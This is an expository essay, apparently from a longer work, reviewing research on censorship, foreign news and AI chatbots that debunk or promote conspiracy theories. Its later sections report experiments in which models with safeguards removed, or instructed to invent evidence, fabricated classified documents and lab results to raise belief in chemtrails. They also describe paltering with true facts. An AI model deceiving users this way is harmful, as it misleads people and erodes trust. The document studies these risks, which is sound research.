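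Chen and Yang also ranked all the students on these outcomes combined. The typical encouraged student moved modestly, from the 47th percentile to the 55th. The effect on those who became regular users was larger. For a typical outcome, Chen and Yang estimate that reading uncensored news changed the minds of about 45% of those who had not already held the more critical view. Comparable estimates for Fox News in the United States are 3% to 8%. One likely reason is that Americans regularly hear the other side, whereas these students seldom had.

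Some students may have hidden their real views, as people under an authoritarian government have reason to do. To check, the researchers asked half the students directly whether they completely trusted the central government, and asked the other half in a way that hid each person's answer. When the study began, the share who did not completely trust it was within a percentage point of 69% in both halves.

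Reading foreign news did not always make the students more accurate. Their forecast for the Shanghai stock market was slightly too low, and they overestimated American growth by more than other students did. The experiment shows the effect of gaining a different source, which is not quite the same as the effect of gaining accurate information. About a quarter of participants dropped out before the end, though at similar rates in every group.

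Students who had known the least or thought best of the government tended to change the most, partly because they had more room to change. The result still favours the hopeful argument, because the people with the most to unlearn did not reject what they read.

### Why so few people looked

More than 99% of the students knew about censorship when the study began, so ignorance of it cannot explain their lack of interest. Chen and Yang think students underestimated how much they would learn from foreign news. Those who read it came to value it more, and 23% of the encouraged group paid to renew their access. Fear of the government seems less important, because a $2.50 prize is unlikely to overcome serious fear. Fear may matter more for people less privileged than students at elite universities, or when the government punishes those who get round the firewall. The researchers also cannot rule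 out habit as an explanation.

Informed students did not spread the news far. When a student learned of a censored event, each roommate without access had about a 12% chance of hearing about it from that student. Someone who has never heard of an event cannot ask about it, and someone who does know may think it risky to mention.

The researchers then simulated giving every student access. The share who knew about the Panama Papers would rise by only 3 percentage points. If the students also received encouragement, it would rise by another 30 points, to 98%. "We need to tell people where to look," Yang told the American Economic Association (2019). The simulation assumes that the government does nothing in response, but the researchers expect that access on this scale would provoke a crackdown.

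A truthful chatbot has the same problem if its users never ask about politics. The plan to democratise China by using AI to defeat censorship also has this problem, unless it gives people a reason to read what the censors hid.

### Foreign broadcasts and re-education

Western governments have mostly tried to increase the supply of uncensored information. The US State Department funded the Lantern Project, which aimed to provide a cheap, stable way round internet censorship. Chen and Yang's results suggest that such programmes will help people who already want foreign news and do little for everyone else.

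Outside media can even help a dictatorship. During the Cold War, East Germany in effect let its citizens buy antennas that picked up West German television. Chen and Yang cite research by Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller, who found that East Germans with access to these broadcasts became more supportive of their own government. Western television may have made life under the regime more pleasant if East Germans watched mostly for entertainment and, like the Beijing students, mostly ignored the news. This result covers one country and one medium, so it does not show that foreign news broadcasts fail in general.

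The Allies attempted something much larger in Germany after 1945. They dismissed many Nazi teachers, withdrew the old textbooks and decided who could publish a newspaper. *The Long Shadow of Nazi Indoctrination*, a commentary, notes that Germans who went to school after the war became steadily less antisemitic. But re-education coincided with total defeat and the end of the Nazi regime, and was later joined by a long public reckoning with the regime's crimes, so the decline cannot show how much re-education achieved by itself. The programme is also a poor model for dealing with a government still in power, because the Allies could replace the schools and the press only because they had conquered the country.

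New information was often not enough to change the views of people the Nazis had already taught. Those born in the 1930s who lived in West Germany had about half a century of free newspapers and broadcasting before the first survey, yet the cohort was still unusually antisemitic. Their views may also have influenced people the Nazis never taught. Voigtländer and Voth found that in towns where the 1930s cohort had unusually many committed antisemites, even people born after 1975 were more antisemitic than the town's voting before the First World War would predict.

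## DebunkBot and the attempt to talk people out of conspiracy theories

Half a century of free newspapers and broadcasts did not undo what Nazi schools had taught many West Germans. But a newspaper prints the same article for every reader, even though people can hold the same false belief for different reasons. A chatbot can respond to the reasons each person gives. In 2024, three researchers in the United States tested whether such responses could weaken belief in conspiracy theories, which explain important events as secret plots by powerful people. They also put a public version of their chatbot, called DebunkBot, online.

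In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, September 2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand proposed that earlier corrections had been too general. Believers often know their theory in detail, and a sceptic who cannot answer their specific evidence tends to lose the argument. A language model has some information about almost every such theory, so it can usually answer on the spot. Many psychologists would still have expected the test to fail, because they thought that conspiracy theories satisfy a need, such as for certainty or control, and that believers therefore dismiss evidence against them.

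### A session with the chatbot

The researchers recruited Americans who take online surveys for money. Each session had five steps.

1. The participant describes a conspiracy theory they find convincing, and the evidence for it.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model made by OpenAI, sums up the belief in one sentence.
3. The participant rates their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).
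4. The AI argues against the theory over three rounds, and the participant replies.
5. The participant rates the same sentence again.

Suppose someone thinks NASA faked the moon landings because the flag seems to wave where there is no air. A general article about the Apollo programme might not mention the flag, but the AI can reply that a horizontal rod along the top edge held it out, a fact it gave participants in a later experiment.

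The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the researchers had told it to "very effectively persuade" them to give up the theory. A control group talked to the same model about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether they preferred cats or dogs.

The AI had the same instruction whatever theory the participant named, even if the theory was true. This happened in 1.2% of cases, such as when people named MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments. The AI did not significantly lower belief in these real conspiracies, but there were too few cases to be sure that it never would. A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims the AI made in a sample of the conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading.

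### How far belief fell

In the first of two main experiments, the AI lowered belief in the chosen theory by 16.8 points more than the control conversation did. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. Belief fell by 21% and 19% from its starting level, which is the source of the widely quoted 20% figure. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory with the AI ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. These figures are from the original publication, and the researchers have since corrected the underlying data.

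Belief fell by 16.8 points, or 1.15 standard deviations, which is a very large effect for an eight-minute conversation. The figure in standard deviations is so large partly because the study included only people who rated their belief in their theory at 50 or above. Their starting ratings were therefore closer together than the general public's would have been, so the same drop in points equaled more standard deviations.

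Costello and colleagues contacted the participants in the first experiment again after 10 days and after two months. Their belief in the conspiracy theory had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

The conversations also affected beliefs that the AI had not discussed. Participants rated their belief in 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversations. Average belief fell by 3 points among people who had talked to the AI about their own theory, and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. For theories that a participant had believed at the start, it fell by 9.4 points in the first group and 3.3 points in the control group. In the second experiment, participants became more willing to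 unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their interest in joining protests, which was already low, did not clearly change. These were stated intentions, and the researchers did not observe whether participants acted on them.

### The correction

In February 2026 the paper won a prize from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*. In May its authors told the journal about problems with their data, and in June the journal published an expression of concern, which warns readers about a paper while editors examine it. The authors had learned that some of their figures were hard to reproduce from the public dataset. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes two faults that they then found. The manuscript and the analysis code applied different rules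 for screening participants, and an error in merging code had added rows to the published dataset that did not belong there.

On 29 September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand added corrected data to their public archive. After screening, the two experiments have 748 and 1,346 participants. The primary analyses include 2,044 people who rated their belief both before and after the conversation, whereas the original paper reported 2,190. The archive's summary still reports that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect lasted two months. Costello and his colleagues told *Science* that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. In June the journal was still checking this, and it is unclear whether a final correction has been published.

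New experiments are more reassuring than a corrected dataset, because a data-merging error in one study cannot affect another. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the results in two experiments at Dartmouth College. The original team also repeated its experiment with new participants and again found a substantial fall in belief in conspiracy theories. The size of the effects reported in 2024 may change slightly, but the effect is real.

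### Removing one ingredient at a time

The 2024 paper could not show why the conversations worked. Participants may have trusted a machine because it seemed neutral, enjoyed its patience and politeness, or given in because the conversation was long. The method of measurement may also have exaggerated the change. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations in two experiments with 2,193 people in total, changing one feature of the procedure at a time to see whether the effect shrank.

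| Condition | Participants | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment (GPT-4)** | | |
| Standard conversation | 333 | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 137 | 13.8 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| Participants told that the conversation was a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
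| Rated sentence left out the participant's own evidence | 164 | 13.3 |
| Belief rated before participants set out their evidence in detail | 137 | 10.3 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or arguments | 129 | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment (GPT-5.2)** | | |
| Standard conversation | 336 | 14.6 |
| One message from the AI, with no conversation | 364 | 11.8 |
| Conversation on an unrelated topic | 203 | 1.4 |

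Only the ban on facts and arguments substantially weakened the effect. Under this ban, the AI still told participants that their theory was false, and it was just as friendly as in the standard conversation. But it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked participants to think about the people affected by the event, such as the victims of the 9/11 attacks. It made less than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other conditions. About 6% of participants who had started above the midpoint of the scale ended below it, compared with 16.5% after the standard conversation.

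The AI persuaded participants rather than manipulating them. Participants who were warned that it would try to change their minds shifted their beliefs about as much as those who were not, so the effect did not depend on hiding the AI's purpose. The AI chose which facts to present, but it presented them openly and participants could reject them.

The two changes to the rating procedure rule out some less interesting explanations. In the original design, the rated sentence often included the participant's own evidence. Someone who believed the moon landing was faked might have lowered their rating only because they became convinced they were wrong about the flag. But belief fell just as far when the sentence left out such details.

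The AI's replies in the short version had about half as many words and a third fewer factual claims, but worked at least as well. A single message had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation, though the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to about 100%. So most of the benefit comes from one good answer to the reasons a person has given.

The first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the whole effect, so friendliness or apparent neutrality might still contribute a few points. The ban on facts also removed sources, precise details and logical argument, among other things, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. But other evidence also suggests that facts and arguments changed people's minds. Across the conversations, belief fell further when the AI used more evidence or cited more sources, while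 rapport and storytelling made no measurable difference. Participants who changed their minds mostly gave the AI's facts and logic as the reason.

Trust in AI helped a little, but in combined data from three experiments, people with low trust in AI still moved 10.7 points further than the control group. Similarly, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the effect is just as large when people think they are talking to a human. Costello and colleagues suggest that people might debunk conspiracy theories as well as AI if they could supply comparable evidence. Few people know enough to do this for any theory a stranger might raise.

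The results also support Mercier's suggestion that people with false beliefs lack an answer to their own objections. Participants who had already heard many arguments against their theory changed their minds as much as those who had heard few. Those who remembered the arguments as weak changed their minds less, perhaps because they expected weak arguments again.

These experiments so far give little support to the hopeful argument's assumption that stronger AI will debunk better. GPT-5.2 lowered belief by about 13 points more than an unrelated conversation did. The 2024 experiments, which used the much less capable GPT-4 Turbo, found differences of 17 and 12 points. The comparison is rough because the participants and screening rules differed. Still, a more capable model may have little to add if believers already get a sound answer to each of their reasons.

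### When few facts exist

If the method works mainly by presenting facts, it should be weaker just after a shocking event, when few facts are available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026). They studied 472 people after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 after the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All participants believed a conspiracy theory about the event, and each experiment took place within 11 days of it.

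The AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories about the Trump shooting by about 7 points more than an unrelated conversation did, and in those about the Kirk killing by 7.5 points more. This is roughly half the effect the team found for older theories. The public knew almost nothing about the man who shot at Trump, so in those conversations the AI used fewer facts and arguments. It more often urged caution while so much was unknown, asked people questions, or told them to rely on credible sources.

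Another group read a fact sheet about the event, which lowered belief by only about a point more than the unrelated conversation did. In *Just the Facts*, a single AI message had worked nearly as well as a conversation, but the AI had written that message to address one person's particular reasons. These results suggest that facts need to address what an individual believes, which a fact sheet written for everyone cannot do.

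Weakening a belief doesn't always make it more accurate, especially in the first days after an event, when a suspicion that looks groundless can still turn out to be partly right. It is safer for an AI to urge people to wait for evidence than to assure them there was no plot when the police do not yet know, because that assurance could be wrong in thousands of conversations at once.

The researchers also checked whether people became less suspicious of later events. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, participants who had had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of thinking that only a select few would ever know the truth about it. The follow-up to the Kirk experiment was less encouraging. Costello and colleagues asked participants about an attack on a church in Michigan, and those who had talked to the AI about Kirk were just as likely as the others to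 suspect a conspiracy. Their belief in general conspiracy claims was about 3 points lower a month later, which was barely statistically significant.

### Antisemitic theories and election denial

Conspiracy theories about Jews are centuries old and closely tied to prejudice, so they are a harder test of the method than theories about the moon landings, which matter little to most people's identity. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied 1,224 American adults who believed at least one of six such theories. Some discussed their theory with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Others discussed working from home, and a third group read a statement saying their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, without arguments against it.

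The AI lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated conversation did, close to the results for theories about moon landings and assassinations. It lowered belief by 9.3 points more than the bare statement did. People who wanted to look respectable to the researchers could also have reported less belief after reading the statement, so that motive does not explain most of the change.

The reasons people gave for their beliefs varied widely. Among participants who discussed the "Great Replacement", the conspiracy theory that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians, 60% of the supporting claims were each made by only one person. A leaflet answering the ten most common claims would have left most of the others unanswered.

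Prejudice changed less than belief. On average, participants did not feel more favourable towards Jews after the conversation, but among the 266 who began with an unfavourable view, favourability rose about 7 points more than in the control group. The method was somewhat less effective for the most antisemitic participants and for those who believed antisemitic theories most strongly.

Rabb and colleagues surveyed 896 of the participants again about a month later. Average belief among those who had talked to the AI about their theory had fallen from 82 to 67, and then rose only to 70. However, belief in the control group had also fallen by then, and the researchers estimate that about half of the original effect remained. The effect was less durable than in the 2024 paper. The experiment did not examine where participants got their theories, so it cannot show how AI would affect people who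 had learned antisemitism from their teachers, as the Germans born in the 1930s did.

Belief that fraud decided the 2020 American election is newer, but a political party's supporters share it and its leader has promoted it. In two experiments before the 2024 election, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested AI conversations on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. One version of the AI tailored its arguments to the information in a participant's claim, and another to the participant's values. Both lowered confidence in the claim more than an unrelated conversation or a statement that the claim was wrong, and neither did better than the other. Before the correction, the original 2024 study reported an effect of 10.6 points on theories about the same election.

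The experiments disagree on whether committed believers are harder to persuade. The Republicans who most firmly believed in fraud changed the most, though they also had the most room to change. In the 2024 study, people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world moved only 5.8 points more than the control group, about a third to a half of the average effect. The results suggest that deep commitment reduces the effect but does not remove it.

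### Rebutting rumours in advance

All these conversations are with people who already believe a theory. "Prebunking" instead gives people a rebuttal before they encounter the rumour. It comes from inoculation theory, which compares an early rebuttal to a vaccine. With AI, people can quickly prepare rebuttals to many rumours. Betsy Sinclair, a political scientist, argues in Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* that this is needed because AI has made fiction cheaper to produce while verified information is still expensive.

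Sinclair, Mitchell Linegar and two colleagues used a language model to write prebunking articles about election rumours, then tested them on 4,293 registered American voters (*Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, 2024). The articles lowered belief in the rumours, and some of the effect remained a week later. They also raised confidence in how the country runs its elections, but that gain disappeared within the week. According to WashU's *Betsy Sinclair Publishes New Article on AI and Misinformation*, the published version found no sign that supporters of either party reacted by believing the rumours more. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) extends the method from articles to chatbot conversations.

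Correcting a particular rumour seems easier than restoring trust in an institution. A reader can check whether officials counted a batch of ballots twice, but no single fact settles whether a whole electoral system deserves confidence. Prebunking also requires someone to predict which rumours will spread and to decide which facts the AI may treat as established.

### Outside a paid survey

The participants had agreed to take a paid survey, and they read what the AI wrote because that was the task. They did not know beforehand that the survey would be about conspiracy theories, so the study did not attract only people who wanted to discuss them. But people who distrust universities may rarely sign up for academic surveys.

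DebunkBot's website gives some idea of how people respond when they aren't paid to take part. It had more than 30,000 visitors in its first few months, and Dollman (2025) examined the data in *Debunkbot Analysis*. Most visitors left before finishing a conversation. Among those who finished and shared their data, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. The most common pair of certainty ratings was 100 before the conversation and 100 after.

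These figures are hard to interpret because there was no control group and some visitors were obviously joking. The users were also mostly well-educated Democrats, whereas conspiracy believers in the first *Just the Facts* experiment were less likely than non-believers to be graduates or Democrats. Dollman notes that about a third of those who finished refused to share their data, and that people suspicious enough to refuse are the ones researchers would most like to study. A debunking chatbot can help only those who choose to talk to it.

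Even among paid participants, the AI weakened beliefs more often than it ended them. After the standard conversation in the second *Just the Facts* experiment, average belief was still 66 out of 100. About 23% of those who had started above the midpoint ended below it, and the rest still thought their theory at least as likely as not. A partial change may be enough for some purposes. For example, a doctor may find it easier to talk to someone who is 66% sure that a vaccine is part of a plot than to someone who is certain, though *Just the Facts* did not test this.

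### From a theory to a movement

Someone who believes the moon landings were fake can still keep their job, marriage and friends, and in an experiment they can change their mind privately by moving a slider on a screen. Members of the Unification Church stood to lose more by changing their minds, and none of the debunking experiments exposed participants to similar losses.

One result in *Just the Facts* comes a little closer. The researchers asked participants whether friends and relatives agreed with their theory. Among the quarter whose friends and relatives agreed most, the AI still lowered belief by 7.3 points more than an unrelated conversation did. So people can become less confident in a belief that those around them share, at least for the length of a survey. But friends who agree exert much less pressure than an organisation that monitors its members and punishes doubt, and nobody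 told the friends how the participant had answered.

The importance of facts suggests another limit. The AI does best when a belief rests on claims that evidence can contradict, such as a claim about why a flag appears to wave. Many movements make some such claims about history, money or their leaders' conduct, which an AI could examine. It has much less evidence to use when the doctrine is that a particular man is the messiah. Galanter's comparison of joiners and dropouts also suggests that members may stay even if the AI weakens their beliefs.

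A movement can also prepare its members to resist the AI. Rabb and colleagues warn that believers may come to see a debunking chatbot as part of the conspiracy, which would strengthen the belief it was meant to correct. They suggest that its operators be open about its purpose and instructions. Openness may reassure an independent person, but a leader could still tell followers not to use the chatbot, or give them one that defends the doctrine. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that AI told to argue for conspiracy theories can raise belief in them.

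None of these experiments recruited members of extremist groups or cults. *Human-AI dialogue research*, by Rand, Pennycook and Costello, lists 16 papers by their team on subjects that include vaccination, climate change and charitable giving, and none of the titles mentions extremist groups or cults. The 2024 paper left open whether the method would work on people active in conspiracy groups. In the Kirk experiment, the AI had no effect on support for political violence, but that support was already very low, at about 12 on a 100-point scale, so there was little to reduce.

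A trial with members of a movement would need to track their behaviour over months rather than rely on a confidence rating. It would have to record whether they kept attending meetings and giving money, whether they spoke to relatives outside the group, and whether they left. It would also need a way to reach them without exposing them to punishment.

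## The same method used to spread conspiracy theories

Someone could also instruct a chatbot like DebunkBot to argue for a conspiracy theory by answering each person's doubts. A movement could use it to win recruits if people are persuaded by whichever side has more to say. But if false claims are harder to defend in conversation, truth has an advantage, and the argument that AI could reduce manipulation depends less on who runs the AI.

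*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, reports four experiments that tested this with 3,996 Americans. In conversations with participants, the AI argued either against a conspiracy theory (debunking) or for one, which the researchers call "bunking".

### People who could go either way

To compare debunking and promotion fairly, the researchers asked participants to describe a theory they were unsure about, with reasons for and against it. The DebunkBot experiments had recruited believers, who have little room to believe more, and testing debunking on believers and promotion on sceptics would have compared groups that differ in many other ways. A language model screened out people who had clearly made up their minds, and the researchers kept only those who rated their confidence between 25 and 75 out of 100. They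 then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against each participant's theory.

In three of the experiments, the AI's instructions for the two sides differed only in the conclusion it had to argue for. In both cases, the AI was told to make the most compelling case it could and was allowed to invent evidence. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned that some information might be inaccurate. Participants wrote about 120 words on average, while the AI wrote between 820 and 2,580, depending on the experiment.

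The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second experiment, which used the standard GPT-4o, belief rose by about 12 points and fell by about 13. OpenAI's safeguards made no detectable difference, and the standard model argued for conspiracy theories just as readily. Belief in theories the AI had not mentioned also rose after promotion and fell after debunking.

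None of the experiments had a control group that talked about something else, so these figures are changes in belief from before the conversation to after it. In *Just the Facts*, belief barely moved after an unrelated conversation, so a control group would probably not have changed the results much. A bigger problem is that conspiracy theories are not always false. One common topic was the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which nobody has ruled out. The experiments therefore compare truth with falsehood only approximately.

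### One conversation about chemtrails

Believers in "chemtrails" think the white trails behind aircraft contain chemicals that the government is secretly spraying. One participant was 49% confident that the government does this to control people's behaviour. The AI endorsed the theory at once. It cited supposedly classified documents and claimed that independent laboratories had found barium, aluminium and strontium in the air. It then described damage to health and wildlife, and expressed sympathy for the participant's growing anger. By the end, the participant was calling on everyone to stand up to the people in power, and was 99% confident that the theory was true.

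The participant began with a vague suspicion, and the AI supplied nearly all the detail. Debunking also relies on precise facts, but few people can check a laboratory finding during a five- or six-minute conversation.

Everyone in the promoting groups then read a notice that the AI might have lied to them, and talked to a second AI that had the full transcript and rebutted the false claims one by one. After that, the chemtrails participant's confidence fell to 10%. Both of this participant's swings were unusually large. In the first experiment, only 8% of people in promoting conversations moved 40 points or more towards the theory.

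### Which side did better

Debunking produced large changes in belief more often than promotion did. In the first experiment, 16% of people in debunking conversations moved at least 40 points, twice the share in promoting conversations. Promotion more often produced small shifts, so it persuaded many people that the theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon it almost entirely.

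The corrections also worked. In the first experiment they lowered belief by about 18 points, which left people about 6 points less convinced than at the start. But the researchers had ideal conditions, because they knew exactly what the first AI had said and could respond within minutes. They also had an ethical duty to correct everyone they had misled, so nobody knows whether the beliefs the AI promoted would have lasted as long as the effects of debunking did.

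The fourth experiment examined what people would say in public. Participants wrote one social media post about their theory before the conversation and another after it, and rated how likely they were to share each. The researchers combined that rating with how far the post leaned for or against the theory. By this measure, debunking had the stronger effect, although nobody actually posted anything.

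Falsehood did better in what people thought of the AI. These are the ratings from the first experiment, and those from the second were similar:

| Measure | Promoting AI | Debunking AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of its arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| New information it gave (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Collaborative, not adversarial (−2 to 2) | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Unbiased (−2 to 2) | 0.14 | 0.19 |
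| Rise in trust in AI (on a scale from 1 to 7) | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The researchers suggest that the promoting AI seemed more pleasant because participants had chosen theories they found partly plausible, so it supported their judgement while the debunking AI had to challenge it. Claims that contradict the official account may also seem more informative because they are surprising. A company choosing between these two chatbots by user ratings would have picked the one that misled people, and its users would have thought it no more biased than the other.

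Debunking was also relatively weaker among people already inclined to believe in conspiracies. These are the people a movement built on a conspiracy theory could recruit most easily.

### Does truth have a built-in advantage?

Some philosophers and psychologists, including Mercier, expect truth to do better in open argument, because false positions lead to contradictions that a listener can notice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) tested this with questions that have a definite answer. For example, if a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, on which day is it half as big as on day ten? The answer is day nine, but many people are tempted to say day five. Participants answered 30 such questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned.

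The AI was more persuasive with true answers than with false ones only when people were already confident. The researchers pooled 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant. They estimate that when people were 50% confident in their answer, the AI was about equally likely to persuade them of a true answer and a false one. At 90% confidence, it was about 17 percentage points more likely to persuade them of the true one. Confidence mainly made people harder to persuade when they were right, and people who were confident but wrong gave way almost as easily as those who were unsure.

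This may explain why promotion and debunking were so evenly matched in the first two conspiracy experiments. Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure, and Jones and colleagues found almost no truth advantage among such people. An AI would probably find it harder to talk a well-informed person into a conspiracy theory. But that offers little protection if a movement looks for recruits among the undecided, or if people mostly ask chatbots about things they do not know.

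The advantage also depended on conversation. When the AI merely announced an answer, people were no more likely to accept a true one than a false one. In a conversation, some false answers were hard to defend. When the researchers assigned GPT-4.5 the wrong answer to the sourdough question, it gave in 54% of the time. The newer GPT-5 never gave in across 702 conversations, but the researchers had dropped the sourdough question by then.

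Human advisers in the last experiment succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, while GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The gap was smaller for GPT-5, but the study was too small to establish that difference. Jones and colleagues suggest that the advantage of truth may shrink as AI becomes more persuasive. If they are right, superhuman text persuasion would make it more important which side the AI argues for.

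In these experiments, the true answer was usually the one the AI would have given if nobody had told it what to argue, so the apparent advantage for truth may partly be an advantage for the AI's own answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already favoured, although judges tended to rate their arguments for the other side as better. A government might therefore gain some of this advantage by training a model to favour its doctrine.

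False claims do not seem to be more persuasive in themselves either. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the most persuasive versions of the AI made 22.1 factual claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and 29.7% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%. But once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate ones made the AI more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

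If the amount of information matters most in persuading people, a liar has an advantage whenever facts are scarce. The debunking AI struggled just after the attempt to assassinate Trump because few facts were available, and an AI that could invent facts would not have had that problem.

Two older studies give less reason to expect truth to have an advantage. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) tested 1,192 people and found that an AI's deceptive explanations persuaded them more than its honest ones. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared two AI models with people who earned money for persuading others. Both models were better than these people at misleading participants, but only one was better at guiding them to correct answers. These results come from different tasks and earlier models, so they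 do not outweigh the finding that truth gains an advantage when people know something about the subject. But they are a reason not to rely on that advantage when people know little about it.

### An instruction to tell the truth

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues tried to favor truth by changing the AI's instructions. They again used the standard GPT-4o, but no longer allowed it to invent evidence. They added a truth constraint, telling the model that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments" and should aim to be both accurate and persuasive.

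Another AI with web access scored the accuracy of each factual claim from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, which did not have the constraint, about 20% of the claims in conversations promoting a conspiracy theory scored below 40, compared with 10% in debunking conversations. Under the constraint, such claims became much rarer in both kinds of conversation. The average score was 90 in promoting conversations, up from 77 in the second experiment, and 91 in debunking conversations.

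The constraint greatly weakened promotion, which raised belief by only 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered it by about 11. One reason is that the AI failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Often it began by supporting the theory but ended up arguing against it as the AI set out accurate facts. In those conversations, belief fell by about 14 points. Even when the AI did argue for the theory, its effect was about two-thirds smaller than in the second experiment.

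The researchers did not register a separate plan for this experiment, so they call all its results exploratory. Its participants were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second experiment. Debunking worked about as well in both groups, so age is unlikely to explain why promotion became so much weaker. The researchers withdrew one instruction and added another at the same time, so they cannot tell which change mattered more, and it may be enough not to invite an AI to lie.

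### Misleading people with accurate facts

The remaining 4.6 points are a problem because the AI was mostly telling the truth. Among the constrained conversations in which the AI promoted a conspiracy theory, belief still rose by about 8 points in the quarter with the most accurate claims. The researchers think the AI was "paltering", or using true statements to create a false impression.

Journalists can do this without meaning to. American University's *Insights and Impact* cites a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. Millions of people saw the story. The doctor did die, but probably not because of the vaccine. *JANUS* (2026), a test of how language models distort facts to pursue a goal, draws on research showing that emphasis and the order of arguments can change people's judgements even when every statement is true.

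An AI under the truth constraint could say that governments have sprayed chemicals into clouds to make rain, and that the CIA once drugged people in secret. Both statements are true, but if the AI never mentioned that aircraft leave trails because water vapour freezes in cold air, a listener might become more confident that chemtrails are real, and a fact-checker checking each statement would find no errors.

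A better rule would require the AI to include the most important facts against its own case. That would be harder to enforce, because someone has to decide which facts are important. The rule would also apply to debunking, since an AI told to refute every conspiracy theory could leave out evidence for one that was true.

### Who wants the constraint

The fourth experiment gave four newer models permission to invent evidence and left their developers' safeguards in place. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4. Of the four, only GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories. GPT-4o, from the same company, had rarely refused, so a developer can make its models much harder to misuse in this way. But people can still use other models, and the first experiment shows what a model can do once someone removes its safeguards.

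Chatbots usually give accurate answers when nobody tells them to mislead. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked popular chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. However, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated misinformation when asked about fake images and false claims, even after the charity had published corrections.

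A truth constraint can reduce such harm only if the chatbot's operator wants it to. A party or religious movement with its own chatbot writes the instructions and can change them without telling its members, who may not notice. Jones and colleagues found that an AI that had argued for the wrong answer four times in a row still persuaded 89% of people on a fifth question they were unsure about, compared with 90% for an AI that had been right every time. When the researchers showed people the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 61% for the AI that had been wrong and 95% for the one that had been right. A closed movement gives its members few chances to see the correct answer, and on many religious and political questions nobody can supply one.

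## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Religious movements and political parties already have human persuaders, from street recruiters to speechwriters. A chatbot adds to their power if it costs less than these people or changes more minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tests whether AI changes more minds in four preregistered experiments, run from October 2025 to May 2026 with 18,978 conversations.

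### How the contest worked

In the first three experiments, people from an online survey panel rated how far they agreed with a position on British policy, from 0 to 100. A website paired them at random with an AI or a human persuader, and they exchanged text messages for a median of 14 minutes before rating the position again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral subject.

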